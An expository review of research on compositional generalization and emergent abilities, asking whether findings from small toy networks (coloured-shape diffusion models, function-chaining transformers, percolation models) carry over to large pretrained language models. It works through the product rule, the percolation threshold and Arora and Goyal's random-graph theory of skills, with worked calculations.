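# Whether toy-model findings about emerging abilities transfer to large pretrained language models

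## Toy studies of composition and what it means for a finding to transfer

Compositional generalization is success on combinations of known concepts or skills that did not occur together in training. Much of the detailed work on how neural networks acquire it uses toy models, which are small networks trained on synthetic data whose generating rules the experimenter knows and controls. In toy models, the ability to combine concepts often appears abruptly, in an order that the experimenter can predict from the data, and sometimes before ordinary prompting reveals it. Large language models learn from hundreds of billions to trillions of words of human writing, and nobody knows the rules that generated it. Knowing which toy findings also hold for these models would be scientifically useful and could help people forecast sudden gains in AI capabilities.

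Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, trained a small image generator on three kinds of picture: large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles. There were 2,048 pictures of each kind, 32 pixels on a side, and each came with a code for its size and colour. They tested the network with the code for a small blue circle, a combination that was not in the training data. Early in training, its output for this code resembled one of the three training kinds. With enough further training, it drew small blue circles.

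Language models face tasks with the same structure. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) have a model turn a verb into its "-ing" form, put a word into capitals, and then do both, so that "write" becomes "WRITING". Each operation is a skill, meaning a unit of ability that a task needs, though studies define these units differently. The task that needs both skills is a composite task, and the tasks that test one skill each are its components.

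### Pretraining, loss and scale

A neural network passes its input through layers of simple units. The weights, which are the strengths of the connections between units, determine the output, and training repeatedly adjusts them to reduce the network's errors. A language model's first and longest training stage is pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large corpus.

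The loss measures how bad the model's predictions are. It is the average, over all tokens, of minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A loss of 2.2 means that the geometric mean of these probabilities is e<sup>−2.2</sup>, or about 11 per cent. Developers save copies of the weights during training, called checkpoints. Researchers can test these later, which is usually the closest they can get to observing an ability as it emerges.

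Scale means the number of parameters (weights), the amount of training text and the amount of computation. Pretraining loss falls so regularly with scale that engineers fit curves to it, called scaling laws, and use them to plan training runs. Nobody can tell from these curves which skills a model will gain, or when. Liu and colleagues point out that the loss falls smoothly even while particular skills appear at particular moments.

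### Emergence over training and emergence over size

Much of the later argument about such moments goes back to *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022). The paper defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. On a plot against scale, performance stays near chance up to some threshold and then rises well above chance. One example is arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, then jumped at about 2 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations, in the version with 13 billion parameters. For Google's LaMDA, the jump came at about 10<sup>23</sup> operations and 68 billion parameters.

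Those two thresholds differ by a factor of five, so the definition doesn't tie an ability to a fixed model size, and Wei and colleagues never claimed that it did. On 14 tasks, Google's PaLM with 62 billion parameters beat chance, while the larger LaMDA (137 billion) and GPT-3 (175 billion) did not. Wei and colleagues suggest that better data or details of the architecture may explain the difference.

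Researchers also dispute how sharp the jumps are. If a test gives credit only for an exactly right final answer, gradual improvement in the steps can look like a sudden jump. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) reviews a follow-up study in which some of the jumps became gradual when performance was scored on a continuous scale, and notes that other researchers doubt how general that result is. The paper proposes reserving the word "emergence" for a network's formation of new, compressed internal descriptions, which does not require a jump. For comparing toy models with large ones, it is enough to call an ability emergent if it goes from nearly absent to present over a short stretch.

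A sudden jump means different things in Wei and colleagues' plots and in most toy studies. In Wei and colleagues' plots, each point is a separate model, and a jump means that a large model can do what a smaller one can't. Toy studies mostly follow one network through its training, so a jump means that the network can do something at step 40,000, say, that it couldn't do at step 30,000. In *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) saw a toy image generator gain composite abilities suddenly over epochs, or passes through the training data. Yet the hypothesis they drew from this concerns what happens as networks grow in size and computing power. A year earlier, Wei and colleagues had asked for nearly this experiment, in which researchers would build a synthetic task out of several sub-tasks and see how each one improves with scale and unlocks the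 combination. Okawa and colleagues built such a task, but tracked performance over training time instead of scale.

The public debate is mostly about model size, because people worry about the next model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 experts wrote for policymakers, lists the sometimes unpredictable emergence of new capabilities as one of the difficulties of managing AI. A toy result about training steps is relevant to that worry only if something connects training steps to model size.

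Pretraining loss is the best candidate. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same corpus and tested checkpoints of each on 12 datasets. When they plotted performance against loss, the three models fell on one curve. On four of the datasets, all exam questions or maths problems, each model's scores stayed at chance until its loss fell to about 2.2, then rose as the loss fell further. On the two exam sets, the bend remained when they scored the probability of the right choice instead of counting right answers. On this evidence, size matters mainly because a larger model can reach a lower loss. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) accordingly treats emergent abilities as transitions within training.

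The connection has limits. Du and colleagues held the corpus, the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) and the architecture fixed, so the figure of 2.2 does not carry over to a model with a different corpus. A plot of pretraining loss also leaves out post-training, the later stages that refine a pretrained model, and extra computation at the time of use. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent gains have come increasingly from these two sources.

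### Three strengths of transfer

The claim that a toy finding transfers to language models can mean that the same phenomenon appears in them, that the same mechanism produces it, or that the same formula predicts it. People easily confuse these claims, but each needs different evidence.

Behavioural evidence is enough to test whether the phenomenon transfers. If toy models gain composite abilities abruptly and after the component abilities, researchers can look for the same pattern in large models using composite tasks with known components, a series of checkpoints, and a score that gives partial credit, so that all-or-nothing scoring doesn't make gradual improvement look abrupt. Liu and colleagues took about 20 checkpoints from the first trillion tokens of each model's training. That is enough to show the order in which models learn tasks, but an ability that arrives between two neighbouring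 checkpoints looks equally sudden whether it took a hundred steps or several thousand.

A claim about mechanism needs more evidence, because different causes can produce the same curve. A composite ability may appear suddenly because the model has only just learned its slowest component, or because the links between skills have passed a percolation threshold, the density at which a random network suddenly forms one large connected cluster. The jump may also come from a test that gives no partial credit. Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, discusses a parallel problem: a language model that matches people on a grammar task may use different computations from those people use.

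Researchers can tell the candidates apart by intervening. They can make one component rarer in the training data and check whether the composite arrives later, or disable the part of the network that carries out a component and check whether the composite fails. The first test requires pretraining from scratch, and a large run can cost millions of dollars. The second requires finding the relevant part of the network. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (2026), a study of two-step reasoning in a small network, warns that mechanisms in larger models may be more spread out and their stages harder to identify.

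A formula can be tested by comparing the number it predicts with the measured result. The product rule, for example, is the hypothesis that the success rate on a composite task equals the product of the success rates on its components. If a model gets each of three components right 90 per cent of the time, the rule predicts that it will get the composite right about 73 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). A rival rule, that a composite is exactly as hard as its hardest component, predicts 90 per cent. The researcher measures the components, writes down both predictions before looking at the composite, and sees which is closer. A curve with free parameters, fitted to the composite scores afterwards, would be much weaker evidence, since many formulas can be made to fit a rise.

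The three can occur separately, so they don't form a ranking with the formula at the top. Scaling laws, for example, are formulas that work well without an agreed mechanism. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) reports that no theory can yet reliably predict their exponents from first principles. Language models might also build composite abilities out of components, as toy models do, and still break the product rule, because a model that fails on one component of a question tends to fail on the others as well.

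Simon and colleagues also describe a case in which transfer works. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights, and finding a good one for a huge network by trial and error is expensive. If the network's settings are scaled correctly, the best learning rate stays nearly constant as the network gets wider, so engineers can tune a narrow network and reuse the value in a wide one. But both networks in their illustration train on the same text, so the result only has to hold across a change of size, while a toy finding about composition also has to hold across a change of data.

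### Toy models as model organisms

Okawa and colleagues justify working with coloured circles instead of large models by comparing their approach to biology. Neuroscientists work out neural mechanisms in mice and fruit flies, where they can control nearly everything, and then test the resulting hypotheses on the human brain. Toy models are meant to serve the same purpose, letting researchers form hypotheses and rule out wrong ones with few resources.

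Ramesh, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Capabilities of Autoregressive Transformers*, give a more specific reason. When a commercial chatbot correctly adds up a list of numbers and cubes the result, outsiders can't tell whether it combined two skills or recalled something similar from its training data, because they don't know what the data contains. Nobody has a list of the basic skills the chatbot started from, either. In a toy experiment, the researcher can leave small blue circles out of the training set and know that a network that produces one did not memorize it.

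Simon and colleagues argue for toy models by analogy with physics, where people learned what to look for in messier systems by studying the hydrogen atom and the harmonic oscillator (an idealized spring). They concede that building a theory all the way up to language models will be hard, and that highly simplified data have left a gap between what theory predicts and what networks do in practice. In the near term, they hope for local theories, which each explain one piece of a large model.

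Researchers who run toy experiments tend to be careful about claiming that their findings transfer. Okawa and colleagues warn that findings in animals do not transfer directly to human medicine, and that their own are not "definitive conclusions that can be directly transferred to modern large generative models". Park and colleagues present their general claim as a hypothesis. *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026), a study of two-layer networks, includes the same caveat about scale and describes its result as a proof of possibility.

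A toy model's proof that something is possible transfers in one respect, because one small counterexample is enough to disprove the claim that networks of a certain type can never apply a rule absent from their training data. Millière calls this kind of contribution a "how-possibly explanation", a philosophers' term for an account of how something could come about that leaves open whether it does come about that way. But most of the toy findings on composition are about when abilities emerge and in what order, and a single example establishes very little about either.

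The comparison with mice is also weak in one respect. Mice and people share much of their anatomy by descent, so a biologist has some reason to expect shared mechanisms before running any test. A toy network and a language model instead share a training method, the repeated adjustment of weights to reduce error, and sometimes an architecture. The networks of Ramesh and colleagues are transformers, the design behind nearly all language models. The image generator of Okawa and colleagues is a different kind of network with a different kind of output, so any claim that transfers from it to language models has to rest on what the two have in common.

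### Where the two settings differ

In toy studies, experimenters know which concepts the data contains because they put them there. Okawa and colleagues used shape, colour and size, with two values each. No such list of concepts exists for natural text. Liu and colleagues wrote 53 simple tasks and chained them into 38 composite ones, but they do not claim that the simple tasks are the true smallest units of what a model computes.

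Toy studies also involve far fewer concepts and skills than large language models do. Three concepts with two values each give eight combinations. Ramesh and colleagues, working with strings of symbols, got about 4 million combinations from chains of five functions, but they used only 21 basic functions. BIG-Bench, a single collection of tests for language models, has more than 200 tasks, and there is no accepted count of the skills that ordinary text requires.

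Toy datasets usually contain each kind of example in roughly equal numbers. Park and colleagues made the same number of pictures for every kind of circle, and Okawa and colleagues sampled their 5,000 training images uniformly, except where they deliberately made one class rare. Word frequencies in natural text, by contrast, follow Zipf's law, a power law that Simon and colleagues count among the regularities of real data. Very roughly, the thousandth most common word appears a thousandth as often as the most common one.

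Finally, a toy network typically trains on only one task, and its loss measures performance on that task, whereas a language model learns many skills at once from text in which those skills overlap. Du and colleagues trained on a corpus of four parts English to one part Chinese, and their loss averages over every token in it, whether the token completes a sum, a proverb or legal boilerplate.

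## Why composite abilities appear suddenly in toy models

Okawa and colleagues argue that composite abilities appear suddenly because a model's accuracy on a composite task is the product of its accuracies on the parts. A picture of a small blue triangle is right only if its size, colour and shape are all right, so a network that has learned two of the three still scores close to zero. They drew this idea from their toy image generator and then wrote it as a simple formula.

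### Shapes on a cube

The eight combinations of shape, colour and size can be drawn as the corners of a cube, which Okawa and colleagues call a concept graph. An edge joins two corners that differ in exactly one concept. The concept distance of an untrained combination is the number of edges between it and the nearest combination in the training data. In the main experiment, the network trained on large red circles and their three neighbours on the graph: large red triangles, small red circles and large blue circles. Three of the four remaining combinations, such as small blue circles, are at distance 1, and the fourth, small blue triangles, is at distance 2.

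The network was a diffusion model. In training, it received a picture with random noise added and a code for the three concepts, and learned to predict the noise. To draw a new picture, it started from pure noise and removed a little at a time, guided by the code.

To grade the drawings, the researchers trained three simple classifiers, called probes, one each for shape, colour and size. Each probe gave a drawing 1 if its concept matched the code and 0 if it didn't. The researchers multiplied the three results, then averaged the products over 50 drawings per combination at every epoch.

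The network got rough shapes and sizes right by about epoch 4, but it drew nearly everything in red until epoch 10. It began to draw blue shapes at distance 1 around epoch 20, and suddenly could draw the small blue triangle around epoch 40. When Okawa and colleagues added background colour as a fourth concept, the order by distance still held up to distance 3. These epochs mark when the network first drew the correct image from an ordinary prompt, which may be later than when it acquired the ability.

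Okawa and colleagues also graded the network's attempts at the small blue triangle with an additive score, which gives partial credit for each correct concept. That score rose smoothly, while the multiplied score, which is all-or-nothing, stayed low and then jumped. They call the smooth curve deceptive because it suggests steady progress towards something the network can't yet do. Critics of emergence tend to see the all-or-nothing score as the misleading one.

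The probes' separate curves show that the delay came from colour, which the network learned last, after it had largely learned shape and size. When two factors are close to 1, the product is close to the third. So multiplication explains why the composite score stayed low for so long, but the speed of the final jump mostly reflects how quickly the network learned to colour that shape blue.

Rarity can't explain why colour came last, because triangles and small shapes were each just as rare as blue ones. *Swing-by Dynamics in Concept Learning and Compositional Generalization* (Yang, Park and colleagues, 2024) offers a better explanation, which is that the order depends on how much changing each concept changes the picture. They trained a diffusion model on circles of two sizes and two colours and varied the contrast between the colours. With a strong enough contrast, the model learned colour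 before size.

The experiment also doesn't test the product rule, because the rule is partly built into the score. A drawing passes only if all three concepts are right, but whether the pass rate equals the product of the three separate accuracies depends on how often errors occur in the same drawing. If a network gets size and colour each right in 80 per cent of its drawings, the product rule predicts that both are right in 64 per cent. The true figure could be anything from 60 per cent, if the two kinds of error never coincide, to 80 per cent, if they always do.

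### Rare concepts and real faces

In another experiment, Okawa and colleagues varied the number of training pictures of one class from 0 to 300. About 10 large blue circles were enough for the network to quickly learn to change colours. It began learning to change shapes only once the number of large red triangles passed a threshold. In both cases the network needed more examples to draw untrained combinations than to draw trained ones.

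A newer experiment suggests that the variety of the examples matters more than their number. Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, trained diffusion models on up to 8 shapes and 16 colours, using about 15,000 pictures each time. The models got about 40 per cent of the shape-colour combinations missing from the training data right when each shape appeared in two colours on average, and all of them right when each shape appeared in six or more. Adding more pictures of combinations already in the training data brought no consistent gain.

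Okawa and colleagues also used 15,000 photographs of faces from CelebA, a public dataset, with gender, smiling and hair colour as the three concepts. The findings carried over in part. The network generally learned distance-1 combinations before distance-2 ones, but it learned one distance-1 combination even before the combinations it was trained on. The researchers attributed this to gender bias in the data, which contained more women than men. The scores are also harder to interpret than those for shapes, because the three classifiers were right 96, 86 and 95 per cent of the time. The product of these is 78 per cent, so even perfectly generated faces would score well below 100 per cent.

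### The formula

Okawa and colleagues' formula treats learning as a series of coin flips. Suppose a composite ability needs n components. At each training step, the network has a probability p of learning any component that it still lacks. The chance that it still lacks a given component after t steps is (1 − p)<sup>t</sup>, so the chance that it has learned that component is 1 − (1 − p)<sup>t</sup>. If the components are independent, the chance that it has learned all n is the product of n such terms:

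P(n) = (1 − (1 − p)<sup>t</sup>)<sup>n</sup>

To find when this probability reaches a threshold c, take the nth root of both sides and solve for t:

t = ln(1 − c<sup>1/n</sup>) / ln(1 − p)

With p = 0.01 and a threshold of one half, a single component takes about 69 steps, a composite of five takes 203 and a composite of ten takes 269. After the first few components, doubling the number of components adds only about 69 steps, but the number of possible combinations grows exponentially with it. Okawa and colleagues conclude that a network trained for long enough will undergo an "explosion of capabilities".

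The formula gives a probability, so its smooth curve describes an average over many runs of the coin-flipping model, or over many composites of the same size, rather than the progress of one network. In a single run, the composite ability appears in one step, when the last component arrives. When Okawa and colleagues compare the formula with their diffusion model, they apply it to one network's accuracy. This requires reading 1 − (1 − p)<sup>t</sup> as the network's accuracy on a component at step t, which turns the formula into the product rule plus an assumption about how each component improves.

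### How sudden the curve really is

Okawa and colleagues say that the curves get much sharper as n grows. The table gives the steps at which the formula reaches 10, 50 and 90 per cent, again with p = 0.01. A time constant is the time it takes for the chance of still lacking a component to fall to 37 per cent of its earlier value, which is about 100 steps here.

| Components | 10% | 50% | 90% | Rise from 10% to 90%, in time constants | 90% step divided by 10% step |
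|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.5 | 69 | 229 | 2.2 | 22 |
| 10 | 157 | 269 | 454 | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| 100 | 376 | 495 | 682 | 3.1 | 1.8 |

Measured in steps, the rise gets slightly longer as components are added, then levels off at about 3.1 time constants. It levels off because for large n the formula is close to exp(−n e<sup>−t/τ</sup>), where τ is the time constant. Multiplying n by ten then moves the whole curve 2.3 time constants to the right without changing its shape. At its steepest, the ten-component curve climbs less than half as fast as the single-component curve does at the start.

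The wait before the rise, however, gets longer as components are added. After 100 steps, the chance of having a single component is 63 per cent, while the chance of having all ten is 1 per cent. Because the wait is longer, the rise takes up a smaller share of the total time. A single component needs 22 times as many steps to reach 90 per cent as to reach 10 per cent, while a composite of a hundred components needs only 1.8 times as many.

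So whether the curve looks sudden depends on the horizontal axis. Plotted against training steps, a composite ability appears late but improves at an ordinary pace. On a logarithmic axis, where equal distances represent equal ratios, the rise gets narrower as n grows. Researchers usually plot training compute on a logarithmic axis because it spans several orders of magnitude, as it did in Wei and colleagues' arithmetic example. A composite ability would look sharper on that kind of plot than if the same data were plotted against training steps.

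Even this relative sharpening requires many components of similar difficulty. Suppose that nine components have p = 0.01 and a tenth is ten times harder, with p = 0.001. The composite then reaches 50 per cent after about 700 steps instead of 269, and reaching 90 per cent takes about 9 times as many steps as reaching 10 per cent, instead of 2.9 times. The composite's curve looks much like the hard component's own because that component largely determines the timing. Colour had the same effect in the shapes experiment.

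### Components that interfere with each other

The formula assumes that a network learns an ability's components independently and never forgets one. Both assumptions hold in the simplest network that Yang and colleagues analysed, which has a single layer. They replaced pictures with points in space, gave each concept its own axis, and trained networks to reproduce their input. The training points formed one cluster on each axis, and the test point combined all the concepts. The single-layer network learns each concept independently, and its progress on each follows 1 − e<sup>−at</sup>, the coin-flipping curve in continuous time. The rate a is higher for concepts with a stronger signal and more varied examples.

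In deeper networks, the concepts interfere with each other. The output first moves towards the correct combination, then turns towards the training cluster with the strongest signal, and later approaches the correct combination again. The error on the new combination therefore falls, rises and falls again. Yang and colleagues saw the same pattern in their diffusion model as it learned to draw small blue circles.

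Tasks can also compete for the same training steps. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Physics of Skill Learning*, trained a small network on two unrelated tasks, one ten times as common as the other. The network made rapid progress on the rarer task only after it had finished learning the common one. Such competition can delay composites. At p = 0.01, a component takes 100 steps to learn on average. Ten components learned side by side take about 290 steps on average, but ten learned strictly one after another would take about 1,000, and the waiting time would grow in proportion to n instead of its logarithm.

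Concepts are closer to independent in fully trained networks. Sethi and colleagues asked trained models for one value outside the training range, such as an unusually large circle, and checked whether the other concepts stayed correct. They mostly did, except when the unusual value was position. In a model with four concepts, asking for a shape outside the usual area cut shape accuracy from 100 to 32 per cent, though colour accuracy stayed at 100. The product rule does not hold when concepts fail together like this.

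Okawa and colleagues found a clear case of forgetting in their network. They trained it on a set in which every small shape was a triangle, and it then drew small triangles when asked for small circles. Further training on small circles didn't fix this and overwrote what the network had learned before.

### Whether composition comes free

The formula's largest assumption is that a network with all the components can combine them without further learning. Experiments on chaining functions can test this directly, because the experimenter can train a transformer on the individual functions alone. In the experiments by Ramesh and colleagues, each function changes a string of six symbols, either by replacing symbols using a lookup table or by rearranging them, and the prompt lists the functions to apply. Networks trained only on single functions could not chain them.

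When the networks wrote out the result of every step, they could carry out nearly all of the 3,125 possible chains of lookup functions after training on between 30 and 100 of them. When they had to give the final answer directly, they failed on new chains even after training on 2,000. Ramesh and colleagues explain this failure by the order of the layers. To apply function F and then G in one pass, a network must have G in a later layer than F. To apply G and then F, it needs the reverse, so it may have to learn copies of each function in several layers.

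Direct answers did work for pairs of one lookup function and one rearrangement, where training on 250 of the 625 possible pairs was enough. Ramesh and colleagues suspect this is because the two functions act on separate features of the string, namely which symbols it contains and their order. Colour, shape and size are also separate features, so drawing coloured shapes may be one of the easier kinds of composition.

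Some apparent successes at composition with direct answers may instead reflect test chains that have the same overall effect as training chains. For many strings, for example, sorting the letters and then moving each one forward in the alphabet gives the same result as doing the steps in reverse order. Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) removed such equivalents in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, so that no test chain had the same overall effect as a training chain. The accuracy of small transformers trained only on final answers dropped to near zero. Networks also trained on the intermediate steps instead became less accurate as functions appeared in positions and pairings that had been rare in training.

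Diffusion models can't always combine the concepts they have learned. Sethi and colleagues trained models on three quarters of the combinations of shape and number of objects. These models were perfect on the trained combinations, but on the rest they got the shape right only 10 per cent of the time and the number 46 per cent. Models did much better on most other pairs of concepts at the same coverage, so the difficulty depends on which concepts are being combined. Pretraining doesn't entirely remove this difficulty. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) reports that when small pretrained language models were fine-tuned on two component skills, the composite skill emerged "to some extent" as the components improved.

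The order of learning also depends on the data. Ramesh and colleagues found that a transformer learned short chains before long ones when it was trained on single functions and very few chains. When it was trained on 25 random chains, most of them long, it did better on long chains first, and with 50 random chains there was no clear order. These results count against the idea that simple abilities always come first. They fit concept distance better, since a single function is an unusual task for a network trained on long chains.

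### Predictions for language models

The toy results lead to four predictions that researchers can test on language models, given a series of checkpoints and some knowledge of the training data:

1. A model learns the components before the composite. No checkpoint should do well on a composite task while doing badly on one of its components. The transformers trained on long chains are an exception, so the prediction applies only where the training text contains plenty of examples of the components on their own.

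2. Composite tasks follow the product rule. If every component succeeds 90 per cent of the time, composites of two and four components should succeed about 81 and 66 per cent of the time. Results consistently above the product suggest that the components fail together, and results below it suggest that combining them has a cost of its own.

3. A model learns composites in order of their distance from the training data. Combinations that differ in one respect from something in the data should appear at earlier checkpoints than combinations that differ in two. Natural text has no concept graph, so a test needs a substitute for distance, such as how often the concepts occur together.

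4. A component needs a critical number of training examples. Below that number, every composite that depends on the component should fail, however common its other components are, and above it those composites should improve quickly.

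## Theories that derive skill thresholds from random graphs

Okawa and colleagues' formula treats each composite ability separately and predicts that a network gains it once it has learned the last component. Another group of theories represents all of a model's skills together, as points in a graph with random links, and derives how dense the links must be before the model can handle combinations it has never seen.

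### Links, paths and the percolation threshold

A bipartite graph has two kinds of node, and each link joins one kind to the other. Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2025), in *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, give an example with three entities (man, lawyer, telephone) and three properties (walk, stoic, ring). Suppose the training sentences mention walking men, stoic men, walking lawyers and ringing telephones, but never a stoic lawyer. The graph still has a path from "lawyer" to "stoic" through "walk" and "man". A learner that groups entities by shared properties can therefore infer that lawyers may be stoic too. No path connects "lawyer" to "ring", so the data don't support inferring that lawyers ring.

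Percolation theory describes how such a graph changes as random links accumulate. At first the graph consists of many small clusters. Once the density of links passes the percolation threshold, a giant cluster forms that contains a sizeable share of the nodes.

A short calculation shows where the threshold lies. Let E be the number of entities, K the number of properties, and p the chance that a given pair has a link. An entity has links to about pK properties, and each of those has links to about pE other entities. Two steps from any entity therefore lead to about p²EK new ones. If that number is below one, the chain of links dies out, and if it is above one, the chain keeps growing. The threshold is the value of p at which it equals one:

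p<sub>c</sub> = 1/√(EK)

This threshold corresponds to about √(EK) links in total. With E = 900 entities and K = 18,000 properties, about 4,000 random links out of 16.2 million possible ones are enough to reach it.

### A toy language with three transitions

Lubana and colleagues tested whether a transformer's learning follows this rule. They invented a language with 900 entities and 18,000 properties, divided equally among ten classes. A valid sentence is grammatical and gives an entity only properties from its own class. In training, each entity appeared with only 15 per cent of its class's properties. A small transformer learned to write valid sentences, put scrambled sentences back in order, and write sentences containing given words.

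They also proposed a stricter definition of emergence, with three conditions. Performance on a task that needs the ability must improve discontinuously, several tasks must improve this way at once, and the model must at the same time learn a regularity in the data that these tasks depend on. Grammar is such a regularity, because every task that calls for a well-formed sentence gets easier once a model learns it. Under this definition, researchers who can measure the regularity directly can tell when the tasks that depend on it are about to improve.

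The network went through three transitions. It learned the grammar after about 100 training steps. After about 1,000 steps, it went from almost never matching verbs with suitable subjects and objects to always doing so, and its scores on unscrambling and sentence building jumped shortly afterwards. After about 10,000 steps, it began to learn which descriptive properties go with which entities. Its score on this had stayed just above 10 per cent, the level expected from guessing among ten classes, then rose to between 30 and 35 per cent. Lubana and colleagues calculate that memorized pairs could account for 20 per cent at most, so the network must have inferred pairs it had never seen.

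The percolation model is meant to explain only the transition at 10,000 steps. Training adds links to the graph by showing the network more pairs. With the number of entities fixed, the number of steps needed to reach this transition should grow in proportion to √K, where K is the number of properties. In the experiments, quadrupling the number of properties roughly doubled the number of steps needed, as predicted, and did not change the timing of the grammar and verb transitions.

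The experiments confirm how the transition moves, but not where it occurs. The formula puts the threshold at about 4,000 distinct pairs. The network trained on a new batch of sentences at every step, so it must have encountered that many pairs well before step 10,000. Perhaps it needs to train on each pair several times.

The transition at 10,000 steps is also a bend in the curve rather than a jump. After it, the score grew with the logarithm of the number of steps. This is compatible with percolation theory, in which the giant cluster starts small and grows continuously. But the model does not cover the abrupt jump at 1,000 steps, which looks much more like what people usually call emergence.

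The rule also fails for one of the tasks that depend on descriptive properties. The training time before the network could unscramble descriptive sentences grew in proportion to K<sup>1.5</sup>, so quadrupling the number of properties made it eight times as long. In an earlier version of the paper, Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024) reported that doubling the number of entities changed this exponent to about 2, while the exponent for matching entities with properties stayed at 0.5. They have no explanation yet. The failure matters for forecasting abilities because percolation predicts an underlying regularity well but not the point at which the network can unscramble sentences, a task with a visible result.

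Lubana and colleagues are modest about how widely their model applies. A workshop version, *The Concept Percolation Hypothesis* (2024), calls it "a qualitative theory", and the published paper leaves tests on real language models, such as the public Pythia checkpoints, to future work.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo objected in 2023 that all-or-nothing scoring creates such jumps. Lubana and colleagues reply that their network's loss, a continuous measure, drops at the same moments as the scores jump. They add that a score with partial credit is useful only if it measures progress on the task. For example, if the right answer to a sum is 21, a digit-by-digit score rates 22 and 11 equally because each has one digit that is off by one, although 22 is much closer.

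### Skills mixed at random in text

Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, apply random graphs to large language models and reach a very different conclusion. Their graph links pieces of text, each between a paragraph and a few pages long, to the skills needed to understand them. In the theory, "nature" creates each piece by drawing k skills at random and producing a text that requires all of them.

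The loss connects this graph to real models. No model can bring its loss to zero, because writers have a real choice of next word. Models can reduce only the excess above this minimum. Arora and Goyal use the scaling law for DeepMind's Chinchilla models, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens:

L = 1.61 + 406.4/N<sup>0.34</sup> + 410.7/D<sup>0.28</sup>

The 1.61 is the unavoidable part of the loss, and anything above it is excess. For a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the scaling law gives a loss of 1.86, so the excess is 0.25. If parameters and tokens both grow tenfold, the loss falls only to 1.73, but the excess roughly halves to 0.12. A small change in the loss can therefore come with a large change in what a model gets wrong.

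Arora and Goyal assume that simple multiple-choice questions could expose the misunderstandings behind the excess loss. They borrow an example from the computer scientist Terry Winograd: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." If the question is who feared violence, a model that gives the two groups equal probability has a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. All of that loss is excess, because a person would know the answer. They also assume that a model's average loss on such questions stays within a factor of about 1.1 of its excess loss on ordinary text.

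If a model makes errors on 5 per cent of pieces, it is tempting to conclude that it fails on about 5 per cent of the pieces for each skill. But the errors could be concentrated on a few skills. Arora and Goyal have no theory of where a real model's errors fall, so they allow for the worst case, in which an adversary chooses the faulty pieces after seeing the graph. Let θ be the share of pieces with errors. Their theorem guarantees that at least a share 1 − α of skills have errors on at most a share βθ of their pieces, provided that

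kθ · KL(αβ, α) > H(θ)

Here H(θ) = −θ log<sub>2</sub> θ − (1 − θ) log<sub>2</sub>(1 − θ), and KL(q, α) = q log<sub>2</sub>(q/α) + (1 − q) log<sub>2</sub>((1 − q)/(1 − α)).

In the proof, the adversary can choose from about 2<sup>M·H(θ)</sup> sets of faulty pieces, where M is the total number of pieces. For any one of these sets, the chance that a share αβ of its links falls on a particular group containing a share α of the skills is about 2<sup>−M·kθ·KL(αβ, α)</sup>. If kθ·KL(αβ, α) is sufficiently larger than H(θ), a random graph almost certainly contains no such set.

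If each piece needs 8 skills and 5 per cent of pieces have errors, the theorem guarantees that at least 80 per cent of skills have errors in no more than 16.5 per cent of their pieces. With 16 skills per piece, the limit drops to 13 per cent, because errors are harder to concentrate when each faulty piece counts against more randomly chosen skills. Arora and Goyal infer that, at equal loss, complex text should produce skills more effectively than simple text. They say this matches what experts believe, but they know of no study of scaling laws that tests it.

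### From single skills to combinations

Arora and Goyal extend the theorem to combinations of skills by joining text pieces together. Suppose a model's excess loss has halved, so that half as many pieces have errors. Joining the pieces at random, two at a time, produces double pieces that each need 2k random skills, or k random pairs. At most a share θ of the double pieces contain an error, the same share as for single pieces before the loss halved. The theorem therefore gives pairs of skills the guarantee it previously gave single skills. The same argument works for combinations of m skills if the loss falls by a factor of m, as long as m is no larger than k.

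Growing both the model and its training data tenfold halves the excess loss, which doubles the number of skills that the model can combine as well as before. Each such step takes about a hundred times as much computation, because computation grows with the product of model size and data size.

Arora and Goyal illustrate the rule with a language of 10,000 skills and a model that is good at single skills after training on 10<sup>10</sup> tokens, roughly the amount used for OpenAI's GPT-2. A larger model trained on 10<sup>13</sup> tokens should handle most combinations of eight skills as well as the smaller model handles single skills. There are about 2.5 × 10<sup>27</sup> such combinations, so its training text can contain only a tiny fraction of them.

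They call this "slingshot generalization" because, at first sight, it gives a model more competence than ordinary learning theory allows. Guarantees in learning theory usually require examples of a task, but here a model succeeds on vast numbers of skill combinations without any examples of them.

Compositional generalization is built into the theorem's premises, and the theorem calculates how much of it they imply. Scaling laws describe loss on text that the model did not train on. If this text mixes skills at random, most of its combinations are new to the model, so a low loss already means that the model handles new combinations well. For small errors, the product rule leads to the same doubling. If the error rate on each skill falls from 10 to 5 per cent, the success rate on pairs is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90 per cent, which equals the earlier success rate on single skills.

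This theory predicts that skills emerge gradually, and Arora and Goyal think "slow emergence" is the more accurate term for what most tasks show. The theory implies that common skills tend to come before rare ones, but it can't predict when a model will acquire a particular skill. The loss may fall faster on news than on mathematics, for example, and the theory can't predict either rate.

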